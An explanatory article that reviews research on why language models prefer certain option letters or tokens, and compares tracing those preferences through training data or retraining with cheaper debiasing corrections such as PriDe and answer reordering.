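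These queries had answers of several words or sentences, so the conclusion may not hold for a single letter. A passage with an influence of 0.1 on the gap between A and B could account for a noticeable part of a gap of 0.5. An influence that large seems unlikely for letters as common as these, but nobody has measured it.

Sindlinger and colleagues provide more direct evidence that causes can be diffuse. For each fact their model had learned, they removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both things the fact connects, such as Warsaw and Poland, and often sentences that mentioned only one. Accuracy on facts with enough support in the text fell by less than four percentage points, from 20.5% to 17.3% in the model trained on Wikipedia. The filters will have missed some sentences, but the model could apparently also answer many questions from indirect evidence.

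Chen, Luo and Pan (2026), in *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, tested whether researchers can trace a diffuse cause at all. They studied induction heads, parts of the attention layers that help a model continue a repeated pattern. If a text has mentioned "Harry Potter" and the word "Harry" appears again, an induction head makes the model more likely to predict "Potter" next. For the output f, they used a measure of how well a head does this and restricted the gradients to that head's weights. They then scored all the text that Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters were trained on while these heads formed.

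Retraining the models without the highest-scoring samples, which made up at most 10% of the text, made the heads form later or more weakly. Repeating those samples made the heads form sooner. Removing or repeating the same number of random samples had little effect. The top samples often contained highly repetitive text, such as XML, LaTeX and meaningless strings of repeated characters.

In the smallest model, the top 10% of samples accounted for up to half of the positive influence. Yet the heads eventually reached a similar strength with or without these samples. They also continued to develop when the researchers randomly excluded 95% of the samples from training during this period. The high-scoring samples therefore affected how quickly the heads formed more than whether they formed.

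So a diffuse cause can sometimes be traced. No single document was essential, but Chen and colleagues still used the scores to find a kind of text that made a measurable difference. They also generated artificial text with the same repetitive patterns, and adding it strengthened the heads by 10% to 16% by the end of the period in models of four sizes.

Removing training text might have a more lasting effect on a model's preference for the option letter A than on its ability to recognise repetition. Recognising repetition helps a model predict almost any kind of text, so it can still learn to do this after researchers remove the best examples. But some documents push a model towards A and others push it towards B. Removing a group that mostly pushes towards A would change the balance, and further training on the remaining text would not restore it.

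### Has anyone traced an arbitrary preference this way?

No published study seems to have applied training data attribution to an arbitrary token preference, such as choosing A over B or giving 42 as a random number. Sindlinger and colleagues' experiment with paired sentences comes closest in method, but one sentence in each pair was correct. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) traces a general tendency, the refusal of requests by the tuned version of Llama 3.2 3B, but only to 200 pairs of finetuning examples. Izzo cites earlier work suggesting that some behaviours depend on statistics of many documents and may not come from individual ones.

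The smaller Pythia models would be good for testing this because their training text is public and each size was trained with ten seeds. Researchers could average the gap between A and B over many questions, with the labels shuffled and each letter correct equally often. This would still take only a single query, because the gradient of the average gap equals the average of the gradients for each question.

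Researchers could score each document only where an option letter occurs, so that the rest of the text doesn't hide the signal. They could then add up the scores for each kind of text, such as exams, question-and-answer pages and computer code. The totals would be rough, because the effect of a group of documents isn't simply the sum of their individual effects, but they could still show which kind of text pushes the model most towards A. If the same kind ranked first for most seeds, researchers would have a specific group of documents to remove before retraining the model.

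## What happens to a preference when the training data are changed?

Retraining is the most direct test of a suspected cause, and it works best when researchers change only one thing in the training text. If the retrained models consistently behave differently, that change caused the difference.

In *Rewriting History*, Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues (2025) describe a method for such tests. Researchers choose questions on which a model shows the behaviour, find the training documents they suspect of causing it, edit those documents, and repeat that part of pretraining from a saved copy of the model. The edits can be as small as swapping the gender of pronouns in documents that mention certain professions, which Nadkarni and colleagues did to study gender bias. The method requires copies of the model saved during training, the internal state of the training algorithm at those points, and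 the exact order of the data, and few developers release all three.

For option letters, researchers could exchange the contents of options A and B in every question and correct the answer key to match. In the earlier hypothetical exam format, where the answer was A 31% of the time and B 26%, this would make B the answer 31% of the time and A 26%, while leaving the text otherwise almost the same. Deleting questions with the answer A would also change the shares, but it would remove their subject matter too. As a control, the researchers could train other models on a version with two wrong options exchanged, which disturbs the text similarly without changing the shares.

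If the model copied these shares, its logit gap between A and B would go from 0.18 to −0.18, a change of 0.35. If the gap again had a standard deviation of 0.1 across seeds, this change would be more than five times its standard error with five runs on each version of the text. With only one run on each, the researchers could not estimate how much the gap varies across seeds. If the gap narrowed but A stayed ahead, something besides these shares must also favour A, such as its use as a word.

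Nobody seems to have published an experiment that changes the training data to see what happens to an unexplained token preference. The closest experiments change how often certain names appear in the training data, how many options the practice questions have, or how much text there is about one product.

### Frequency first, then position

In *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison*, Chan, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained small models to answer questions such as whether France or Brazil is larger. A model that doesn't know the correct answer is in much the same position as one choosing between equally good tokens. It could pick France because France occurs about three times as often in the training text, or because the question mentions France first. Brazil is larger, but only knowledge of the two countries' areas would favour that answer.

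Chan and colleagues trained models with the GPT-2 architecture and 163 million parameters (the conference abstract gives 124 million) for two epochs on about a billion tokens. Most of the data was ordinary text from OLMo-2's pretraining corpus, but they added sentences that correctly compare two countries. They varied the share of these sentences from zero to 1% and trained three models with different random seeds on each mixture.

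Every 200 steps, they asked the model about pairs of countries in both orders and fitted an equation to its choices:

log[p / (1 − p)] = b + w × log(n_1/n_2) + u × log(v_1/v_2)

Here p is the probability that the model picks the country mentioned first, n_1 and n_2 are the numbers of times the two countries have occurred in training so far, and v_1 and v_2 are their areas. The constant b captures a preference for the first or last position. A preference for a particular country can't affect b, because each country comes first as often as it comes second. Chan and colleagues judged how much each term mattered by leaving it out and measuring how much worse the equation predicted the model's choices.

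| Share of comparison sentences | Choice by frequency | Choice by position | Choice by area |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | Early, fades by step 1,000 | Lasts to the end | Never appears |
| 0.01% | Early, fades by step 1,000 | Lasts to the end | Never appears |
| 0.1% | Early, fades by step 1,000 | Brief | From about step 2,500 |
| 1% | Early, fades by step 1,000 | Absent | Within the first 1,000 steps |

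The early preference for frequent names was nearly identical in all four mixtures, so it must have come mainly from the ordinary text. Fehlauer and colleagues saw a similar early stage in the Pythia models. Since this stage is short, a token's overall frequency probably explains a model's preferences better early in training than at the end. Even late in training, though, the models were more accurate when the correct country was also the more common one, so frequency still had some influence.

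The preference for a position appeared even when the researchers added no comparison sentences, so a model can develop one without reading many similar questions whose answers come first or last. The preference disappeared only when the model learned to compare areas, which suggests that a model relies on position when it has little other basis for an answer. Ok and colleagues' finding that answers flip mostly when a model is undecided fits this well.

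Which position the model favors is less clear. Chan and colleagues found that the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2, partway through pretraining, picked the person listed second in both orders for 72.5% of pairs when asked who was born more recently. Later in training, when asked which of two films had earned more, it picked the film listed first in both orders for 42.3% of pairs and the film listed second for only 0.3%. The researchers don't explain the difference.

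### Making every country equally common

Chan and colleagues tested whether unequal country frequencies cause the early preference by making the frequencies more equal. In the mixture closest to natural text, the most common country occurred about 6,800 times as often as the rarest. They selected other passages so that countries occurred about equally often, and made a similar change to the comparison sentences. With both changes, the ratio fell to 11.

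Evening out how often countries were mentioned in the ordinary text made the early preference for frequently mentioned countries much weaker, and doing so in both kinds of text almost removed it. The models also learned to compare countries' areas sooner. The results were similar for questions about the size of countries' economies.

The comparison sentences mattered more, however, when the question was which of two people was born more recently. The early preference was strong if some people occurred much more often than others in those sentences, and weaker if they all occurred equally often. Chan and colleagues suggest that the added sentences could have had more influence here because people are rarer than countries in ordinary text. In that text, the most common person occurred 9,598 times and the most common country 165,998 times. This explanation is plausible, but it would mean that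 we can't predict the effect of a name's frequency in the added sentences without knowing where else the name occurs.

The experiment also changed the subject matter of the training data, not just how often each country appeared. To make countries equally common, Chan and colleagues had to choose different passages, for example fewer about American politics and more about Madagascar. They acknowledge that this could have affected the results. Replacing the names within the original passages would have avoided this problem but made many sentences false.

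### Estimating the effect without retraining

An earlier study, *Measuring Causal Effects of Data Statistics on Language Model's 'Factual' Predictions* (Elazar, Kassner and colleagues, 2022), tried to avoid retraining altogether. It examined BERT and similar models, which fill in a missing word. Given "Barack Obama was born in" and a blank, such a model might choose the place its training text mentions most often alongside Obama, regardless of the rest of the sentence.

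A simple comparison would exaggerate this effect, because the place mentioned most often is frequently the right answer. The standard remedy is to compare like with like:

P(Y | do(X)) = Σ_z P(Y | X, Z = z) × P(Z = z)

The expression do(X) means that we set X ourselves instead of observing it, and Z is anything that influences both X and Y. As a hypothetical example, suppose a model chooses between two countries, and the more common country is also the larger one in 70% of pairs. The model picks the more common country 90% of the time when it is larger and 20% of the time when it is smaller, or 69% of the time overall. It picks the less common country the other 31% of the time, so being more common seems to add 38 percentage points.

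But common countries are more often the larger ones, and the model has partly learned their sizes. Half of the countries in these pairs are the larger of the two, so the formula weights larger and smaller countries equally. The probability of picking a country is then 55% if it is the more common one (the average of 90% and 20%) and 45% if it is not. Frequency accounts for only 10 points, and the model's knowledge of size accounts for the rest.

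Elazar and colleagues drew a diagram of the causes and effects they assumed, used it to decide which variables to adjust for, and compared the most frequent word with the runner-up in the same sentence. They included sentences in which the usual answer is unlikely to be right, such as "X acquired Y" in place of "X worked for Y". In 25 versions of BERT trained with different seeds, being the word that occurred most often with the subject raised a word's chance of being the model's answer by an average of 17.8 percentage points. Being the word that occurred most often with the phrase, whatever the subject, raised it by 9.1 points. Both effects were close to zero in untrained versions.

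The second effect is closer to a token preference, since it resembles giving the letter that most often follows "Answer:" regardless of the question. This effect also depended on more than the training text. Elazar and colleagues trained RoBERTa, a model of a related design, on the same text as BERT. In RoBERTa, the phrase had an effect of 16.6 points and the subject 5.8, almost the reverse of BERT's pattern. They suspect the difference comes from a training task that BERT has and RoBERTa lacks.

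These estimates are correct only if the researchers have measured everything that influences both the frequencies and the answers. Elazar and colleagues call this assumption strong and untestable. In the example of the countries, a country's wealth might affect both how often people write about the country and whether the model calls it large. If the researchers haven't measured wealth, the estimate of 10 points would still be wrong, and the calculation wouldn't reveal the error.

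The method is also a poor fit for option letters, because it needs many comparable cases. Of the four letters, only A is an English word, the first letter of the alphabet and the usual label of the first option, so no other letter is a suitable comparison. Retraining doesn't need a comparable letter, because researchers can change how often A is the correct answer and leave its other properties alone.

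### Two options or ten

Retraining takes much less compute when researchers change only the last stage. Itzhak and colleagues did this by swapping whole tuning datasets between base models, so they could not tell which property of a dataset mattered. In *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026) varied only the number of answer options. They took 8,004 exam questions with ten options each and created easier versions by removing wrong options at random. They then trained Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2-7B with reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers. The questions, correct answers and training method were the same for every version.

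The models then answered new ten-option questions on which each letter from A to J was correct equally often. Models trained on two-option questions chose A and B disproportionately. Models trained on ten-option questions spread their answers almost evenly, and the original models fell in between. The pattern was the same for Llama and Qwen.

The likely reason is that every rewarded answer in two-option training is A or B, so the model is never rewarded for choosing C to J. Guo and colleagues showed that a model can carry an imbalance from two-option questions over to questions with more options, at least when the imbalance comes from reinforcement learning.

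The comparison doesn't show whether the models learned to prefer the letters or the positions, since A and B normally label the first two options. The number of options also changes how often a guess is correct, from half the time with two options to a tenth of the time with ten. Llama scored 52.4% on ten-option questions after two-option training and 58.6% after ten-option training, so after two-option training it may have chosen A and B partly because it was less sure of the answers. Guo and colleagues show the letter choices only in a graph, without exact numbers, and don't report repeating this test with other seeds. A useful further comparison would keep ten options throughout but make A and B correct more often in one version of the training data.

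### Practice on bar exam questions

Training on exam questions can also weaken a preference. Fernandes, Biedenkapp and colleagues (2025), in *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'*, finetuned Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B on up to 1,514 questions from the American bar exam, which tests seven areas of law. They measured the preference for each letter as its share of the model's answers minus its share of the correct answers. Before finetuning, Llama 2 chose C too often, and Llama 3 chose both C and D too often. These preferences shrank as the number of training questions grew. Llama 2's answers were close to balanced after training on 75 to 125 questions per area.

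Fernandes and colleagues believe the preferences faded because the models learned to answer the questions, but this seems unlikely to be the main reason for Llama 2. Its average accuracy rose from 18.5% to 36.8%, but enough finetuning also cut the share of unusable replies from about 43% to less than 5%. If unusable replies counted as wrong, accuracy on the usable ones rose only from about 32% to between 37% and 39%. Most of its answers were still wrong, so they could easily have remained concentrated on C.

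The model may instead have learned how often each letter is correct in bar exams, or just become familiar with the format. The experiment can't separate these explanations because Fernandes and colleagues changed the number of questions but not the distribution of correct letters. It would help to finetune another copy on the same questions with most of the correct answers moved to C. If that copy of Llama 2 still preferred C, the distribution of correct letters would probably matter more than familiarity with the format.

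### Reading about one tool

AI agents often have to choose among online services, or tools, that do the same job, and their preferences have commercial consequences. In *BiasBusters*, Blankenstein, Yu and colleagues (2025) offered seven models sets of five interchangeable tools, rotating the order so that each tool came first equally often. All the models favoured some tools or positions over others.

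One experiment tested whether training a model on text about a tool makes the model choose that tool more often. The tool identifies the language of a text, and Qwen3-8B initially chose it only 0.6% of the time, compared with the 20% it would get from an even split among the options. Another model wrote blog posts, guides and other documents that repeatedly mentioned the tool's name and description, and Qwen3-8B was then trained on about 3.5 million tokens of this material. The tool's share rose to 12.2% after a third of the training, was still 12.2% after two-thirds, and ended at 12.8%.

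The model chose the tool over 20 times as often as before, but still less often than it would under an even split. Blankenstein and colleagues conclude that exposure explains only part of the preference. However, the effect looks smaller than it was because the tool's starting share was so low. The odds of choosing the tool rose by a factor of about 24, which would raise a tool's share from 20% to about 86%.

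The study's main weakness is that it compares the model only with the same model before the further training. Any further training might have changed its choices, and Blankenstein and colleagues don't report training a second copy on similar documents about a different tool. If that copy started to choose the other tool and still didn't choose the first, exposure to the documents would clearly be the cause. Even then, the cause might not be repetition alone, because the documents also explained what the tool does. Their other tests suggest that such explanations matter, since changing tools' descriptions affected the choices more reliably than changing their names.

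### From small experiments to full pretraining

Chan and colleagues trained each of their small models in about two hours on four processors. They could not repeat the experiment with the 32-billion-parameter OLMo-2, which was pretrained on about 5 trillion tokens, so they examined 26 saved copies of each of four OLMo-2 models.

The large models' preferences appeared in largely the same order as the small models'. In the earliest checkpoint of the largest model, name frequency was the best predictor of its choices in 15 of 18 versions of the task. Nine versions asked for the smaller or earlier item, where picking the more common name is usually wrong, and frequency was still the best predictor in eight of them. This makes it unlikely that the model was just showing partial knowledge of the answers. But nobody changed the large models' training text, so the only evidence that unequal frequencies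 caused their early preference is that they behaved like the small models.

Model size also affected how long the preferences lasted. On the question about countries' areas, the OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters continued to choose by position, while the 13-billion-parameter model began to choose by area after about a trillion tokens and the largest after about 400 billion. A preference that seems permanent in a small model can therefore disappear in a larger one. This may not apply to arbitrary choices. A request for any label on a list has no single correct answer for a model to learn, so a preference for the first position could persist at any size. Grok 3 always picked the first label, which would fit this explanation but doesn't confirm it.

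Experiments on later training show that certain data can create or weaken a preference in a model that has already learned a great deal, but the original preference may have arisen in another way. Blankenstein and colleagues trained their model on millions of consecutive tokens about one tool, with no other text afterwards to dilute the effect. In pretraining, the same mentions would be scattered among trillions of tokens and could have much less influence. On the other hand, Blankenstein and colleagues and Fernandes and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights, which may have limited how far the preferences could move.

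Nadkarni and colleagues' recipe is closer to real pretraining because the edited documents stay in their original places among the other text. However, it covers only the training between two saved copies of the model. A preference that formed earlier might barely change, and the edited documents might appear to have almost no effect on one that builds up slowly over the whole of pretraining.

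## Why does removing a preference cost so much less than tracing it?

Retraining on edited text can show what caused a preference, but people who only want fair answers don't need to know the cause. They can use behavioural debiasing, which corrects a preference through prompts, reordering or adjusted output probabilities. Correcting a preference among four letters requires only a few numbers that measure how strongly the model favours each one. Those numbers don't depend on what produced the preference, so the correction takes little work but explains little about the cause.

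The remedy that takes the least effort, asking the model to be fair, doesn't work. Zheng and colleagues told GPT-3.5 that they had shuffled the options and that it should consider them without bias. The standard deviation of its accuracy across the four answer letters on MMLU rose from 5.5 to 6.1 percentage points. Asking it to reason step by step lowered the figure only to 4.5.

### Averaging over answer orders

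A more reliable remedy is to ask each question with its options in several orders and average each option's probability. Four options have 24 possible orders, but Zheng and colleagues found that the four rotations work well. Each option has each letter once across the rotations, so a preference for A helps all four options.

Averaging each option's probability across the four answer orders would recover the right answer, heat, to the radiator question that Ok and colleagues put to Phi-3-mini. The model answered A in every order, but heat kept a large share of the probability throughout, while each wrong option did well in only one order. A majority vote would not have helped, because the model chose a different option each time.

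Asking again in the same order works less well than changing the order, because the preference is still there. Didenko and colleagues describe a test in which GPT-4 judged other models' answers. Spending the same $6.38 on different orders instead of extra samples in the same order raised its agreement with human judges from 60.9% to 62.5%.

The drawback of averaging is that every answer costs four times as much for as long as the model is in use.

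### Dividing out a prior

An alternative is to measure the preference once and remove it from every later answer. Contextual calibration, which Zhao and colleagues introduced in 2021, measures the preference with an input that has no content. They showed GPT-3 one negative and one positive film review with their labels, then "N/A" in place of a third review. GPT-3 gave "Positive" a probability of 61.8%, although "N/A" should be no more positive than negative. To correct later answers, they divided each label's probability by its probability after "N/A".

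Suppose a real review gets 60% for "Positive" and 40% for "Negative". Dividing by 0.618 and 0.382 gives 0.97 and 1.05. After rescaling, "Positive" has 48%, so the answer changes to "Negative". Across several tasks, the method raised accuracy by up to 30 percentage points. But it assumes that "N/A" is neutral, and Ok and colleagues cite later work in which estimates from content-free inputs did harm.

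PriDe, the method that Zheng and colleagues developed for option letters, uses real questions instead. It assumes that the model's probability for a letter combines a preference for the letter with a belief about the option:

P(letter) ∝ prior(letter) × belief(option with that letter)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. Over the four rotations, each letter is attached to every option once, so the average of the belief terms is the same for all letters. Any remaining difference between the letters must come from the prior:

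prior(letter) ∝ exp[average over orders of log P(letter)]

Zheng and colleagues estimated the prior from a small sample, such as 5% of the questions. They then asked the remaining questions in one order only and divided the probabilities by the prior. Here is a hypothetical example:

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model's probability | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Prior | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
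| Probability divided by prior | 1.05 | 1.90 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Corrected probability | 27% | 48% | 15% | 10% |

The correction changes the answer from A to B because the prior favors A by 0.69 logits, while A was ahead by only 0.10. If the model had given A 70% and B 20%, A would still have won after the correction. Zheng and colleagues saw the same pattern in real models, where PriDe mostly changed answers the model had little confidence in, usually to one of its original top two choices.

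This calculation doesn't depend on where the prior came from. It also doesn't depend on whether the model favours the letter A or the first position, because PriDe removes both preferences together. Ok and colleagues added several kinds of artificial preferences to models' logits on MMLU questions, and PriDe largely removed them. Those preferences had no source in any training text, so a successful correction isn't evidence that a preference came from the text, the tokenizer or any other source.

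### Multiplying an order by its reverse

Wei and colleagues proposed asking each question only twice, once with the options in their original order and once in reverse, then multiplying the two probabilities that each option receives. For GPT-3.5 on MMLU, this raised accuracy by about 2.5 percentage points over the average of the two orders.

Reversing four options swaps A with D and B with C. Multiplying an option's probabilities from the two orders adds their logarithms, so the option that starts at A gets the bonuses of both A and D. If the model adds 0.3 to the logit of A, 0.1 to B, −0.1 to C and −0.3 to D, each pair adds up to zero and the preference disappears. But if it adds 0.2 to both A and D and subtracts 0.2 from both B and C, the bonuses don't cancel. Ok and colleagues found that about half of a typical preference remains after this kind of pairing.

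They compared PriDe with this reversal product on benchmarks with four or ten options per question. The percentages below come from average changes in the logarithms of the flip rate (how often reordering the options changes which one is chosen) and the skew (how unevenly the answers that change are spread across the option letters).

| | No correction | PriDe | Reversal product | PriDe, then reversal |
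|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change in flip rate | – | 0% | −42% | −42% |
| Change in skew | – | −32% | −24% | −37% |
| Accuracy gap between best and worst letter (points) | 16.7 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| Change in accuracy (points) | – | +0.5 | +2.8 | +2.9 |
| Change in questions with the same wrong answer in every order (points) | – | +0.3 | +6.2 | +6.6 |

PriDe mainly changed which letters the unstable answers fell on, while the reversal product mainly made answers more stable. Both methods lowered the standard deviation of accuracy across letters from 0.064 to 0.036, so that measure alone would not have shown the difference. The difference matters when a benchmark is used to rank models. Changing the order of the options reversed the ranking of 15.4% of model pairs both before and after PriDe, compared with 10.6% after the reversal product.

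If PriDe's assumptions held exactly and it had the right prior for each question, each corrected answer would stay the same in every option order. The flip rate hardly changed, so the estimated prior was inaccurate, the preference varied from question to question, or the assumptions failed in some other way. Ok and colleagues could not tell which. If the preference varies between questions, its source can't be a fixed bonus for each letter.

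The reversal product's greater stability is also less of an improvement than it seems. In about two in five of the questions where the model's answer stopped flipping, it settled on a wrong one. In nine out of ten of these cases, the model had already chosen that wrong option more often than any other across the different option orders. The method had reduced the influence of order and exposed an ordinary mistake, which correcting for letters or positions cannot fix.

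### Coin flips with outside help

A random choice has no correct answer to recover, so the aim is to match a requested distribution. Forbidding the favourite doesn't achieve this, as GPT-4o showed when it switched from 42 to 37. Dividing by a prior does, but if all numbers from 1 to 100 are equally good, a full correction gives each a 1% chance, and a random number generator can do that without a language model.

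*Flipping Against All Odds* (Xiao, Zenn et al., 2025) adapts rejection sampling, a standard statistical technique, for models that return only text. A program proposes a 0 or a 1 with equal probability, then prompts the model to accept or reject the proposal, given the distribution the user wants. If the model rejects it, the program makes another proposal.

Suppose the user wants 30% ones. The model should accept every 0 and three in seven of the 1s, or about 43%. Fourteen proposals would then produce seven 0s and three 1s on average. If the model instead accepted 53% of the 1s, an error of 10 percentage points, they would make up about 35% of the accepted results, an error of only about 5 points.

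Xiao and colleagues tested 101 target probabilities, with 100 samples for each. When they prompted Llama 3.1 70B for samples directly, its share of ones missed the target by an average of 0.196. With rejection sampling, the average error was 0.060. A perfect sampler would still miss by about 0.03 by chance, so the method removed most of the avoidable error. Some of the improvement came from the wording of the prompt, since the error fell to 0.117 even when every proposal was a 1 and the program added no randomness.

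For a fair coin, however, the target distribution is the same as the program's, so the model should accept every proposal, and all the randomness comes from the program. Xiao and colleagues agree that an external random number generator is more efficient when available, and they intend their method for situations where the model can't use one.

The method needs at most about two calls for each result it keeps, if the model accepts proposals as often as it should. It leaves the model's logits unchanged, so the model will still be biased when a user asks it directly for a coin flip. The method also helped less with a more complicated distribution. It reduced the error by about a third when the task was to simulate the number of ones in five flips, compared with about 60% for a single flip in the same test.

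### What each approach costs

We can estimate the cost of a prior correction by counting arithmetic operations. Processing a token takes about two operations for each of the model's weights. Suppose we ask a model with 12 billion parameters 50 questions in four orders, with 200 tokens in each prompt. That is 40,000 tokens, so the cost is

2 × 12 billion × 40,000 ≈ 10^15 operations

Fifty questions is a realistic number. Ok and colleagues used 5% of each benchmark, or about 58 questions from ARC-Challenge and 27 from their MMLU subset.

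Training takes about six operations per weight for each token, because it also computes gradients. The Pythia models trained on about 300 billion tokens, a figure that *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest* (2026) gives for two of the smaller ones. For the version with 12 billion parameters, the cost of one training run is

6 × 12 billion × 300 billion ≈ 2 × 10^22 operations

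This takes over twenty million times as much compute as estimating the prior. The ratio depends only on the number of tokens, because model size cancels out. For the 5.9 trillion tokens of Olmo 3's main pretraining stage, it would be over 400 million.

According to *Pythia* (2023), training the 12-billion-parameter model took 72,300 GPU-hours on A100 chips, or more than eight years on a single chip. At the same speed, estimating the prior would take about 12 seconds.

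A convincing trace would need more than one training run, because chance in training also affects preferences. Five runs on the original text and five on an edited version would take 723,000 processor-hours. Mistakes also add computing time. Training one Pythia model of each size took 136,070 processor-hours, but the whole project used four times as many, because the developers trained every model on two versions of the text and then had to repeat all of it.

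Researchers can save many hours by using smaller models. Ten runs of the 410-million-parameter Pythia would take about 25,400 hours. But a small model may not share the larger one's preference, since the two sizes of Llama 2 had different preferences.

Counting strings in the training text takes much less computation than retraining. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, indexed 1.4 trillion tokens in about two days on one machine with 128 processor cores. The index takes 7 bytes per token, or about 10 terabytes in total, and each count takes less than 20 milliseconds. At 20 milliseconds each, 100,000 counts would take about half an hour.

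*Infini-gram mini* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reduced the storage by compressing the text and keeping only one in 32 entries of the suffix array. Its index of the Pile took 1.3 days to build on one machine and occupies 0.59 terabytes, less than half the size of the text. Counting is slower, taking up to 0.4 seconds for short strings. The index also stores characters instead of tokens, so a search for "17" will find "2017" and "170" unless the researcher includes the surrounding spaces or punctuation.

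Training data attribution is much closer to retraining in the computation it needs. A method that scores every document has to compute a gradient for each, which takes about as many operations as training on the text once. For the 8-billion-parameter model and 160 billion tokens that Chang and colleagues used, that is about 8 × 10^21 operations. A model trained with another seed needs a new set of gradients. Searching only a sample reduces the computation. For example, scoring 5 billion tokens with a 12-billion-parameter model would take about a sixtieth of the computation for the full training run, but the sample might not include the documents responsible for the preference.

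| Task | Computing | Storage |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate a letter prior, 12B model | 10^15 operations | Negligible |
| Index the Pile (Xu and colleagues) | 1.3 days on one machine | 0.59 terabytes |
| Index 1.4 trillion tokens (Liu and colleagues) | 2 days on one machine | 10 terabytes |
| Compute gradients for 160 billion tokens, 8B model | About 8 × 10^21 operations | 87 terabytes |
| Train a 12B model once on 300 billion tokens | About 2 × 10^22 operations | – |
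| Train it ten times | About 2 × 10^23 operations | – |

### Costs other than computing

Counting answer letters is computationally feasible, and public indexes already cover the Pile and several other large collections, but the count is still missing. Computing therefore can't be the only obstacle, and most of the remaining work lies in finding the relevant exam questions.

Outsiders can't trace preferences in many commercial models because the training data hasn't been released. Cohere's Command, for example, prefers the label RV, but nobody outside the company can count how often RV appears in its training text. Anyone with access to the model can still correct for the preference by shuffling what the four labels stand for.

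Researchers who have the training text must also decide which stage of training to search, and the rewards in reinforcement learning may leave no text to search. They can remove a preference without knowing this history because they only need to change the finished model.

Tracing is also difficult because there are so many things to count. A single count has a one in 24 chance of matching the model's ranking of the four letters by luck, but if someone tried 20 unrelated counts, the probability of at least one match would be 57%. To guard against chance matches, researchers would have to choose the count in advance or test it on other models and formats.

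It is also unclear when a trace has succeeded. A correlation with the counts, a high attribution score and a change after retraining are all evidence of a cause, but researchers haven't agreed on a threshold for any of them. A correction is easier to judge, because anyone can reorder the options and see whether the answers still favour one letter. The result can still depend on the measure used. Ok and colleagues cite a study in which PriDe improved the standard deviation of accuracy across letters but worsened two other measures of bias.

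### Where corrections fail

PriDe and the reversal product need the model's probabilities, which companies often withhold. Didenko and colleagues conclude that reordering the options is the only workable remedy for models that return only text. Zheng and colleagues estimated GPT-3.5's probabilities by sampling 100 answers to each prompt and calculating the share that chose each letter. For 50 questions in four orders, that would take 20,000 calls instead of 200. Any letter that never appeared in the 100 answers would have an estimated probability of zero, which has no logarithm, so PriDe's formula would need a further adjustment.

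A prior can also become outdated when the task changes. Zheng and colleagues found that priors usually transferred between subjects, but accuracy could fall slightly when the new questions were very different, as when a prior from humanities questions was applied to ARC. Solved examples in the prompt can change which letter a model prefers, so each new format may need its own estimate. At 10^15 operations each, a thousand new estimates would take a tiny fraction of the computation for one training run, so the greater danger is failing to notice that an old estimate no longer fits.

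Correcting one preference can leave others untouched. Abdallah and colleagues placed the correct answers at random positions and still found that models chose popular wrong options. A letter prior can't fix this, because the popular option may have any letter. They therefore estimated a separate prior from each option's popularity and divided it out, which raised accuracy by up to 54.1 percentage points when the wrong options were especially popular. That gain is weak evidence about ordinary questions, because in their hardest test every wrong option was more popular than the correct one, so always choosing the least popular option would have scored 100%.

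Preferences in free text are even harder to correct, because there is no short list of options to reorder. To correct the overuse of "goblin" by adjusting probabilities, a developer would have to know how likely the word should be in every context, including stories about goblins. Instructing the model to avoid the word, as OpenAI did with Codex, can reduce that habit but does nothing about related habits that nobody has looked for.

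Even after a perfect correction, developers would not know whether the preference would return in the next model or whether the same cause affects other behaviour, such as where the model puts the right answer when it writes exam questions.

### When finding the source is worth the cost

Saving compute is never enough reason to trace a letter preference in a model whose probabilities are available. The difference is smaller when each question has to be asked with its options in several orders. Asking in three extra orders takes about 1.4 × 10^13 operations per question for the 12-billion-parameter model. After 1.5 billion questions, the extra computation would equal that of a full training run. PriDe would avoid most of it when probabilities are available, so the comparison matters mainly for models that return only text.

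Tracing a preference is more useful when developers will reuse the data that caused it. GPT-5.5 probably inherited its preference for goblins this way, from examples in its finetuning data. Correcting one model's output would leave such examples in the data used to train the next one. Once developers know the source, they can filter it out before a training run they were already going to pay for.

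If a developer corrects the preference only in its own product, the correction also would not reach other companies that train on the model's answers, and those companies may not know the preference exists.

Tracing can also begin with a step that takes less compute. Estimating a prior for 100 saved copies of a 12-billion-parameter model would take about 10^17 operations, or roughly 20 minutes on one chip at Pythia's training speed. The results would show when the preference appeared and whether it grew during a particular stage, so researchers could rule out much of the training data before building an index or retraining.
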